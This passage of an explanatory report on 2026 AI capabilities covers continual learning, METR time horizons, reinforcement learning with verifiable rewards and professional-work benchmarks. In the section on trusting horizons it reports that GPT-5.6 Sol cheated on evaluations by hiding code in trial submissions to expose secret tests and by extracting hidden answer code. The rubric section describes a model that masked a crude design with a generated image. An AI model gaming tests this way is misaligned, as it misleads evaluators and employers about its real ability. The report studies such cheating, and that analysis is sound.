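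The low gains are still a bad sign, because these tasks give clear and immediate feedback. Systems often failed to correct an early mistake after the feedback showed it was wrong. In a task about disease studies, experts judged that the hidden pattern could be learned, but no system learned it. Newer models may do better, and perhaps no person or system could achieve all of the theoretical gain.

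The order of the tasks also affects the results. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of sequence of coding, research and language tasks, one designed so that partial solutions, evidence or working methods from earlier tasks are useful in later ones, and one without that guarantee. Measuring how much earlier tasks helped with later ones clearly separated good memory designs from bad ones only in the first kind. In the second, gains were often small and memory sometimes made agents worse. Real jobs fall between the two, since an accountant's work on the March accounts helps with April's but not with an unrelated query about customs duty.

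*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closest to actual employment. Its 120 tasks come from 89 professional roles. Each task has five assignments, and a system has to pass one to unlock the next. In one task, a chip engineer lists the bug fixes that affect a product and then needs that list for later tests, patches and customer notices. The model's weights stay frozen, but the harness carries notes and skills forward. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3 per cent of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure.

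Those figures don't show that the system failed to learn. Because a failure ends the task, a system with a constant 75 per cent chance of passing each assignment would pass about 46 per cent of all assignments and complete 24 per cent of the tasks. The results therefore fit a system that is about as likely to pass the fifth assignment as the first. Later assignments are meant to be harder, so the system may be learning just enough to keep up. To find out, one would have to repeat the exam with the memory wiped, as Asawa and colleagues do. The marking is also strict, because an assignment has 27 criteria on average and the system must meet all of them. If failures are independent, a 75 per cent pass rate corresponds to meeting about 99 per cent of individual criteria.

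### Why changing the weights is hard

None of these systems changed its weights. The main obstacle to doing so is catastrophic forgetting, which *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes as a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks after a model trains on later ones. It happens because the model uses the same weights for many skills.

Training a network on a new task can make it fail at an old one, even if the network has only two weights. Suppose it handles invoices correctly only when its weights add up to 10, and both start at 5. It then trains on contracts, which only require the first weight to be 8. Training raises the first weight to 8 and leaves the second at 5, so the sum is 13 and the network gets invoices wrong. Weights of 8 and 2 would work for both tasks, but training on contracts alone doesn't lower the second weight.

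Several methods reduce how much a model forgets about earlier tasks when it is trained on new ones. Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. Distillation trains the updated model to keep giving the old model's answers. Developers can also freeze the old weights and add new ones.

Updating a model while people use it creates further difficulties. The feedback is often unclear, since a client who doesn't reply may be satisfied or may have hired someone else. One model usually serves many customers, so a lesson from one law firm could reveal confidential information to another, while separate weights for every firm would cost more to store and run. Developers would also have to keep retesting a model that changed every day. Errors would be harder to correct than in written notes, which a firm can delete,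 because it would struggle to find a mistaken lesson among billions of weights.

### Google's sleep framework

The most complete recent proposal comes from Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, which Google presented on 27 October in Google Research's *The sleep framework*. In their design, attention serves as short-term memory. After it comes a chain of blocks of weights, in which the first blocks update often and the last ones rarely. Before a fast block updates and loses some of what it holds, the model stops taking in new text and "sleeps":

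1. The system calculates the fast block's update from recent text but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the next, slower block.
3. It trains only these new weights, so that the model with the update behaves like the model without it. The new version has to match the old one's predictions and continue its passages in a similar way.
4. It applies the update and clears the fast block's temporary weights, which makes room for new material.
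5. It "dreams" by writing practice passages based on recent material. It trains temporary copies of itself on the most promising passages and learns to write more of the kind that improve a copy.

Step 3 protects old knowledge by keeping the old weights fixed. In the example of invoices and contracts, this is like giving contracts a third weight of their own.

One experiment tested whether models could answer questions about passages they had trained on but could no longer see. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on one passage at a time or on 200 together. SEAL is an earlier method in which a model writes its own training text.

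| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary further training | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, transformer with two memory levels | 48.1 | 44.3 |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from the practice passages, which SEAL already used, and the full framework adds two or three points. The two-level transformer did almost as well as the four-level version, so the method may not need a very different network, which favours the missing-parts view over the different-system view. But even the best version got more than half the questions wrong, and an employee who had read the company handbook would be expected to do better.

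Other results are more encouraging. The models learned Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their training, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning they lost most of their gains, but with three consolidation stages they kept nearly all of them. The framework also got almost perfect scores on a test with texts of up to 10 million tokens, longer than the six-month record. But that test involves finding simple facts scattered through a long text, which is much easier than applying half a year of a client's preferences. Most of the experiments used small models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a leading model.

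### Teaching facts and editing weights

Researchers at Georgia Tech tried a narrower task, teaching a model about recent events. They invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, such as Brazil winning the 2034 World Cup, so that the answers could not already be in any model's training data. Their method, Synapse, has another language model write news articles, questions, and good and bad answers about each event. It then trains the original model to prefer the good answers.

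Inc. Russia reports that Llama 3.1 answered 73.67 per cent of questions correctly after being updated with Synapse, against 63.32 per cent with one of the best alternatives. Gemma 3 scored 79.07 per cent with Synapse and 53.73 per cent with the alternative. Synapse's advantage was largest on questions that required connecting several events. But the updated models were sometimes worse at recalling exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and searching a database worked better for these. The paper itself, *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026), predicts that performance will suffer more as the number of events grows into the hundreds.

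Synapse therefore seems useful for background knowledge but unsuitable for invoice numbers. A firm could put the reasons for its new pricing policy into the weights and leave the prices in a database. Synapse also teaches the model only facts that someone has already written down, whereas an employee has to work out many of the lessons of a job for herself.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a November 2026 preprint by Fan, He and colleagues, described a model that diagnosed its own failures and changed its weights without ordinary training. The researchers gave the model, which had 27 billion weights, its marked answers to practice problems in mathematics. It could read its weights, write code to change them, and run itself up to 20 times with and without the changes. In the main experiment, the software then tested the proposed edit on reserved problems, and the model decided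 whether to submit it. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent on 490 unseen problems.

The paper presents this as a step towards a model that keeps upgrading itself indefinitely, but the evidence supports much less. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from its automated newsroom, reports that every session began with the original weights, so the gains didn't build on each other. Five of the eight sessions ended with no edit. All the models came from one family, and the three smaller ones either made no edit or failed to improve. The newsroom had found no independent replication by 26 November.

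It also isn't clear that the model learned any mathematics. Many of its original answers had failed because it ran out of tokens, in one case after repeating the same sentence 549 times, and it ran out less often after the edit. Similarly, the Rio Times reports that in an earlier experiment at MIT, GPT-6 Astra edited a small model and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent by stopping it from repeating itself endlessly, but couldn't improve another small model that rarely repeated itself. Removing a bad habit is useful, and people do it at work too, but it is different from learning how a particular client wants her accounts done.

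### How much practice the models need

Sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs, is a separate problem from memory. A system could remember everything and still need a thousand corrections to learn what a human colleague learns from three.

People seem to learn far more efficiently than language models when measured by word count. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day meets about 130 million by the age of 18. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, which is about 8,000 times as many. Even if the daily figure for people were tripled, Chinchilla's training data would be more than 2,500 times as large.

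This comparison is unfair to both sides. The model gets no help from sight, touch or a brain shaped by evolution, but it learns about law, medicine and programming in more depth than any 18-year-old. More importantly, both a new paralegal and the model have done this learning before they start work. A fairer test would give them the same handbook and examples, and compare the paralegal's first weeks with the model's in-context learning.

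In-context learning can be very efficient. In Asawa and colleagues' sales-forecasting task, the best system had clearly improved by the third problem. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 also suggest that the best models can learn small games from little experience, unless their developers had prepared them with similar games. But the models failed on the disease studies, so they don't learn quickly from every kind of evidence.

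Learning in the weights is much less efficient. In Google's experiment, ordinary training on a passage improved the answers by only 1.5 points. The methods that did better had the model write extra practice text, using more computation to make up for limited experience. Greenblatt expects this substitution to be good enough. It should work well for facts, which a model can restate in many ways without changing them. It is riskier for a single correction from a client, because the model has to guess the general rule before it can write the practice text. For example, if a client crosses out "kindly" once, the model could wrongly guess that the client dislikes all polite language and write practice letters that teach it to avoid it.

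The models can learn quickly in context, but they keep only what they learn more slowly in their weights. The sleep framework tries to combine both kinds of learning, and its results on the two new languages are the best sign so far that this can work.

### Whether notes and long context are enough

For many jobs, the memory problem is easier than the figure of 6 million tokens suggests, because most of what an employee reads in six months never matters again. If a partner in a law firm corrects one letter a day, and the draft and the corrected version are 1,000 tokens each, the pairs total 240,000 tokens after 120 days, which fits easily into a context window of a million. These pairs may also show the partner's taste better than any written rule.

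Notes, saved examples and a long context are probably enough in principle for jobs like customer support, routine bookkeeping and drafting standard contracts. These jobs depend mostly on facts, procedures and precedents, which firms already write down because employees leave. The benchmarks show that the models of 2026 often use such records poorly, but fixing that may take only better training and better harnesses, as the sufficiency view holds.

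Notes are more likely to only postpone the problem in jobs where workers keep becoming more valuable for years. A programmer who has maintained the same system for a decade can often tell that a proposed change will cause trouble before she can say why. If a model had to rebuild that judgement from old files every morning, it would need to read more each year, and more of the files would be out of date. A model that learned by updating its weights might avoid this, but so far researchers have used such methods mainly to teach facts, new languages and short exercises. No one has yet shown a model getting better at a profession over months of practice.

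## Whether the models stay reliable over long tasks

A model can finish one long job without getting better at the profession, but it has to avoid or repair any mistake that would spoil the result. LeCun argues that language models can't keep this up for long. Each token they write has some chance of taking the work off course, and they then build on their own mistake. If each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the job, the chance of completing n steps is

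pⁿ.

A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would complete a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it would complete the same task 90 per cent of the time, but a 1,000-step task only 37 per cent of the time.

The arithmetic is right, but one failure rarely ruins a job done in text. A programmer who misspells a name sees an error message and corrects it. Suppose a system notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm. The chance of success is then

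(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ.

If the system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time (p) and catches and repairs 90 per cent of its errors (r), it completes 100 steps 90 per cent of the time. Repairing nine errors in ten therefore helps as much as making a tenth as many. Without repair, the system has an even chance of finishing a job of 69 steps. That rises to 693 steps if it repairs nine errors in ten, and to about 6,900 if it repairs 99 in 100.

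Today's models catch many of their errors, partly because harnesses run tests and show them the results. But some errors produce no error message. If a model wrongly assumes in the third step of a tax return that the client lives in France, all the later figures can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Other errors, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, are discovered too late. LeCun's formula still applies to mistakes like these, and we can only find out how common they are by measuring them.

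### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It had found that AI agents often had the skills for single steps but struggled to string many of them together. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people take one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
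2. A model attempts each task six times, using a harness with suitable tools.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). P is the chance of success on a task of length t, and β sets how quickly it falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50 per cent horizon is h, because P is one half when t equals h. METR reads the 80 per cent horizon off the same curve.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Separate short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

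In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of the results, along with a later one for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, taken from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
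| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because in March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The trend is still steep. In the January figures, the horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 onward and about every 89 days from 2024 onward. Horizons would have stayed short if errors compounded and developers could do nothing about them.

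### How far to trust the horizons

The longest time horizons are based on very few tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and relied on estimates for the rest.

In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task it revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its trial submissions, and on another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

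The horizon then depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating. Suppose a model solves four tasks out of ten honestly, cheats on three and fails the other three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 57 per cent if the evaluator excludes the tasks on which it cheated. Horizons calculated in these ways can't all describe the same ability. For an employer, cheating should count as failure, because a bookkeeper who invents an entry to make the accounts balance hasn't done the job. But METR suspects that the wording of its prompts also affects how often models cheat.

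The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in them would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Claude Opus 4.5’s horizon could then be anywhere from 2 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon. Skilled people also fail at long tasks, and METR ignores failed human attempts when it averages the times. Accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

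The doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for models than 2-minute tasks, but that the usual assumption is roughly right outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress that followed GPT-4 look less impressive, but not the more recent progress from one hour to five.

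### Whether models fail at a constant rate

Toby Ord turned the idea of compounding errors into a model that one can test against METR's figures. He supposes that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. Its chance of success is then

P(t) = 0.5^(t/h),

where h is again the 50 per cent horizon. Setting P to 0.8 gives t = h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), so the 80 per cent horizon should be 0.32 of the 50 per cent horizon.

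On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes. Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27. For GPT-5 it predicts 44 minutes, but the measured value was 25, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Both language models were much less reliable on short tasks than Ord's model predicts.

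This is probably because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would succeed six times out of six on only one task in 64.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces this kind of gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons, even if Ord is right that the failure rate is constant within each task. Suppose a model's 50 per cent horizon is 30 minutes on half the tasks and 50 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each half. Its 50 per cent horizon for the whole collection is then about 147 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon about 22 minutes, both close to GPT-5's actual figures.

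The gap therefore suggests that models fail more often because a task needs something they can't do than because small slips pile up. If so, an employer can learn which kinds of job to give the model, but repeating a failed job is less likely to help, and an unfamiliar job may be one the model can't do. The evidence is imprecise, since the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 on the original suite ran from under two hours to over twenty, and the 80 per cent figures depend on the shape of METR's curve.

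That shape matters even more at the reliability many clients expect. For Opus 4.5, Ord's model implies a 99 per cent horizon of about four minutes, while a curve of METR's type, extended from the 50 and 80 per cent horizons of 289 and 27 minutes, gives about seven seconds. METR doesn't report 99 per cent horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The 99 per cent horizon therefore can't be determined from these figures.

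### Half a million lines of code

Agents have nevertheless finished some very large jobs. Under the direction of one engineer, they ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from one programming language to another in 11 days. It had 535,496 lines of code.

If the agents could not correct mistakes, this would be practically impossible under LeCun's formula. Even if each line had a 99.99 per cent chance of being right, about 54 lines would be wrong, and the chance of getting every line right would be effectively zero. The agents must have corrected many mistakes along the way, though a working program may still contain some.

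A port is unusually well suited to agents. The old program defines what the new one should do, and anyone can run both on the same input to look for differences. The work also divides into many parts, so a mistake in one file needn't cause mistakes in the next. A company that asks for an entirely new product has no old version to compare it with, and may not discover for months that the agents misunderstood what customers wanted. The port is strong evidence that agents can work accurately on a very large scale when errors are easy to detect, but weak evidence about other jobs.

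### Agents in OpenAI's own research

OpenAI has published figures on the work its researchers give to agents, which is much less tidy than benchmark tasks. In September it reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. Its November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents succeeded on their own.

The first two rows of the table give OpenAI's estimates. The other rows come from fitting a METR-style curve to those estimates, treating the tasks as three and six hours long.

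| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

These figures are also evidence against a constant failure rate. If Ord's model held across all this work, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. A success rate of 46 per cent on three-hour tasks would then mean 21 per cent on six-hour tasks, but OpenAI reports 35 per cent.

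The kind of work affects agents' success more than its length does. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when they monitored training runs, 35 per cent when they launched them, and 25 per cent when they wrote code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) adds OpenAI's results for broader categories between August and October: 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. It also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

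How long it takes to find such mistakes affects whether an agent saves any time. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a six-hour task, takes an hour to check the result, and does the whole task herself if the agent has failed. At a 35 per cent success rate, she spends 4.9 hours on average and saves 1.1. If checking took more than 2.1 hours, she would be faster without the agent. At an 80 per cent success rate and an hour of checking, she would spend an average of 2.2 hours. Raising reliability on tasks the agent already attempts can therefore be more useful than extending the length of task it completes with 50 per cent success.

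### Why the real tasks look so much shorter

Ramez Naam, a critic of the forecasts based on METR's chart, makes reliability his main point. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80 per cent horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's data give directly, because Naam allows for faulty tools and for ambiguous or impossible requests. METR's 80 per cent horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours, and extrapolations to newer models are longer still. Naam calculates that such extrapolations are 33 times as long as the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

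The curve in the table supports his figure for OpenAI. It also fits his observation that the 80 per cent horizon has grown slowly, since that horizon rose by about four minutes in seven months while the 50 per cent horizon more than doubled. But two points can't establish the shape of a curve, and 17 minutes is far below the shortest tasks used to fit this one. On METR's own tasks, the two horizons have grown at similar rates.

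Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long tasks take professionals who are new to them. A researcher at OpenAI who knows the code may need a tenth of the time, so a task that takes a newcomer four hours could take her 24 minutes. Naam accepts this difference but points out that a factor of ten doesn't explain a factor of 33. He attributes the threefold difference that would remain to the messiness of real work.

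That explanation seems reasonable, though the choice of tasks may also contribute. Researchers decide what to give the agents, and they probably assign harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI's and Google's figures are also the companies' own estimates, and Naam complains that Anthropic has published nothing as detailed.

METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed from the report most of what METR found most informative. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. Yet people remained in control, and the models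 mainly served as research assistants. Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, though people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without it.

Models can be extremely useful without finishing long tasks reliably, because a person catches the errors and decides what to do next. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part at Anthropic, but it was not yet the main source of the gains.

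### What software tasks leave out

METR's original tasks come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, but most office work has neither. Someone organising an office move, for example, has to find out what each department needs, wait for the landlord to reply, and change the plan when the budget falls. Nobody can write a test at the start that will show whether the move went well. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than paid work, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Agents also did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

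METR has found exponential trends in other fields similar to the one in software, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A model with a 16-hour horizon in programming could have a ten-minute horizon in another kind of text work. If both horizons doubled every four months, the shorter one would take more than two years to reach 16 hours.

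METR has begun to fill the gap. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five chosen tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a collection of conceptual arguments. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's latest evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that abilities were getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

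The models did much worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument needn't involve a long chain of actions, so compounding errors probably don't explain that failure.

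## Work whose quality no program can check

Philosophical arguments like the ones METR used have no answer key, and neither do most of the letters, reports and plans that people write at work. Partly because of how developers train them, the models have succeeded most in mathematics and programming, where a program can often check whether an answer is right.

### Training against an automatic check

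Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the method behind much of this success, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards:

1. The developer collects problems that a program can mark, such as sums with known answers or coding tasks with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts at each problem, including its reasoning.
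3. The program gives an attempt 1 if the final answer is exactly right or the code passes every test, and 0 otherwise.
4. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that successful attempts become more likely and failed ones less likely.
5. The adjusted model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = E[V(x, y)],

where x is a problem, y is the model's attempt at it, V is the program's mark of 0 or 1, and E is the average over all problems and attempts. The model learns only from its own attempts. If 3 out of 16 succeed, training favours those three, but if all 16 fail there is no success to reinforce.

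The method suits mathematics and code because marking takes almost no time or effort. A lawyer who needed ten minutes to mark a memo would need nearly 90 years of full-time work to mark a million. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes how quickly models improved in a subject with right and wrong answers. Five years ago, OpenAI gave the same simple arithmetic problems to a model and to children aged 9 to 12. The children scored 60 per cent and the model 55, and the researchers were delighted.

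### Whether this training adds ability

Yue and colleagues asked whether such training teaches a model anything new. They compared publicly available models before and after the training. Each model got up to 1,024 attempts at a problem, and the problem counted as solved if any attempt was right.

The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the untrained ones overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, an untrained model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts.

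For example, suppose an untrained model solves problem A in 5 per cent of its attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. Training raises A to 60 per cent and lowers B to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model has an average success rate of 30 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent for the untrained model. With 128 attempts at each, the untrained model almost certainly solves A and has a 92 per cent chance of solving B, which the trained model never solves.

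Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Training on a stronger model's solutions did add new abilities.

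The finding is convincing for the models tested, but those had at most 32 billion weights. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the general conclusion and argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model beyond what it could do before. A curriculum puts easier problems first. Success on those can raise the chance of a first success on a harder one, which training can then reinforce.

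"Sharpening" an existing ability can also make a large practical difference. Suppose a solution takes 100 independent steps, and the untrained model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. It will get a complete solution about once in 38,000 attempts, which is too rarely for any employer to use it. If training raises the figure for each step to 99.9 per cent, the model will succeed about nine times in ten.

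The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle the dispute, because outsiders can't give OpenAI's models, as they were before reinforcement learning, thousands of attempts at the same problems. If Yue and colleagues are right, the company's improved pretraining accounts for more of the success.

### When professionals do the marking

When no program can check the work, researchers can ask professionals to judge it. OpenAI did this in GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test covering 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and professional graders compared the models' files with those of human experts.

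At the launch in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47 per cent of the comparisons and GPT-5 38.8 per cent, according to CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts work quality*. GPT-4o, released about 15 months earlier, won or tied 13.7 per cent (BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*). Because ties count in the model's favour, 47 per cent is further from equality than it looks. A model that was as good as an expert and tied a fifth of the time would win or tie 60 per cent.

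Models have improved considerably since then. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, put Claude Opus 4.8 first on its version of GDPval in June 2026, with a score of 1,890. That score compares models with one another, so it doesn't measure how often the model's work is as good as a professional's.

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* to measure how much freelance work AI systems can do from start to finish. Its 240 projects come from experienced freelancers on Upwork, and half of them took a person more than 11.5 hours (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). Each project includes the client's instructions, the necessary files and the freelancer's finished work. Three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

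The best system at launch passed 2.5 per cent of the projects. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reported a score of 16.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, which the leaderboard now lists as 15.8. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3. With so few projects, chance alone could move a score of 15.8 by four or five points in either direction.

Better models account for only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says the newer systems also had stronger harnesses, including a second agent that criticised each result until the first agent had fixed it. Fable 5 also had a spending limit of $150 per project, up from $30 in the original test.

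The index only partly measures text-based work. Many of its projects call for animation, 3D models or audio. Most of the failures at launch involved poor or incomplete products of this kind, as well as bad code, while report writing and data retrieval were among the few successes. A score of 15.8 per cent therefore probably understates what the model could do through a text interface. But the index also leaves out work that requires talking to the client, which is a large part of many text-based jobs.

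GDPval has a similar gap. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both tests are well defined and self-contained. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could do the whole job, because someone else has already found out what the client needs and gathered the files.

Freelancers now also earn money by repairing what models produce. Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* reports that Freelancer.com listings for correcting AI-made work rose by 87 per cent between August 2025 and June 2026. Graphic design was the largest category, but proofreading and content writing were also common. The listings show that many buyers accept a model's draft before discovering that it isn't good enough. The rise doesn't show that the work is getting worse, since it may only reflect wider use of AI.

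### Rubrics and model graders

Professional marking is too slow for most training, so developers look for substitutes. One is a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain. If criterion i is worth wᵢ points, and cᵢ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

A rubric for grading replies to a complaint might give four points for the correct refund, two for explaining how to appeal, and one each for an apology and plain language. Another language model can score thousands of replies on each criterion.

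A rubric turns a vague judgement into several easier ones, but it leaves out anything its writer didn't think of. A letter could earn all eight points on its rubric and still insult the customer. Rubrics can also reward excess if every extra analysis earns a point and nobody deducts points for length.

A grader may also be unable to judge the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge opened the finished files and assessed whether a client would accept them. The researchers adjusted it to accept older models' work at the same rate as human graders, then tried it on two newer models.

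| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge | Minimum share of the judge's acceptances that people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 56% |

The last column follows from the other two. Even if the judge accepted every project that people accepted, people had rejected at least 65 per cent of the GPT-5.5 projects it passed. If a developer trained a model against this judge, the training would mostly reinforce bad work.

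In one of GPT-5.5's projects, for example, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The 3D design was crude and misshapen, so the model used an image generator to make a separate, attractive picture. To notice the mismatch, the judge would have had to open the design in the right software and inspect it, which today's agents are bad at.

Model graders can still be useful. The automated judge ranked the models nearly correctly, and the second agent's criticism improved the finished work. A critic can help by finding one real fault, even if it misses others. Grading for training is harder, because the model learns from whichever of its many attempts score well, including those that score well by mistake.

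### Research, fiction and persuasion

Research combines work that programs can check with work they can't. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. Two cases are very few, and researchers may prefer answers that resemble their own, but the failure is informative because the agents could build what they needed and still didn't produce research that specialists would accept.

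In fiction, even experienced judges disagree about what counts as success. In May 2026 a reader accused the author of "The Serpent in the Grove", a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, of using a language model. The story had beaten 7,806 other entries, according to New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026), and a detection program classified it as entirely AI-written. The author denies the accusation, and detection programs can be wrong.

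A jury's decision is weak evidence of quality when other experienced readers firmly reject it, so even if the accusation were true, the story would not clearly show that a model can write as well as professionals. A columnist in The Straits Times' *AI stories aren't inevitably 'not art'* thought the story so bad that he wondered whether a human had really judged it. A similar dispute began in October over the Caine Prize winner, whose agency also says the work is his own. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Fall of Award-Winning Literature* calls the winning story bland and blames the judges' taste.

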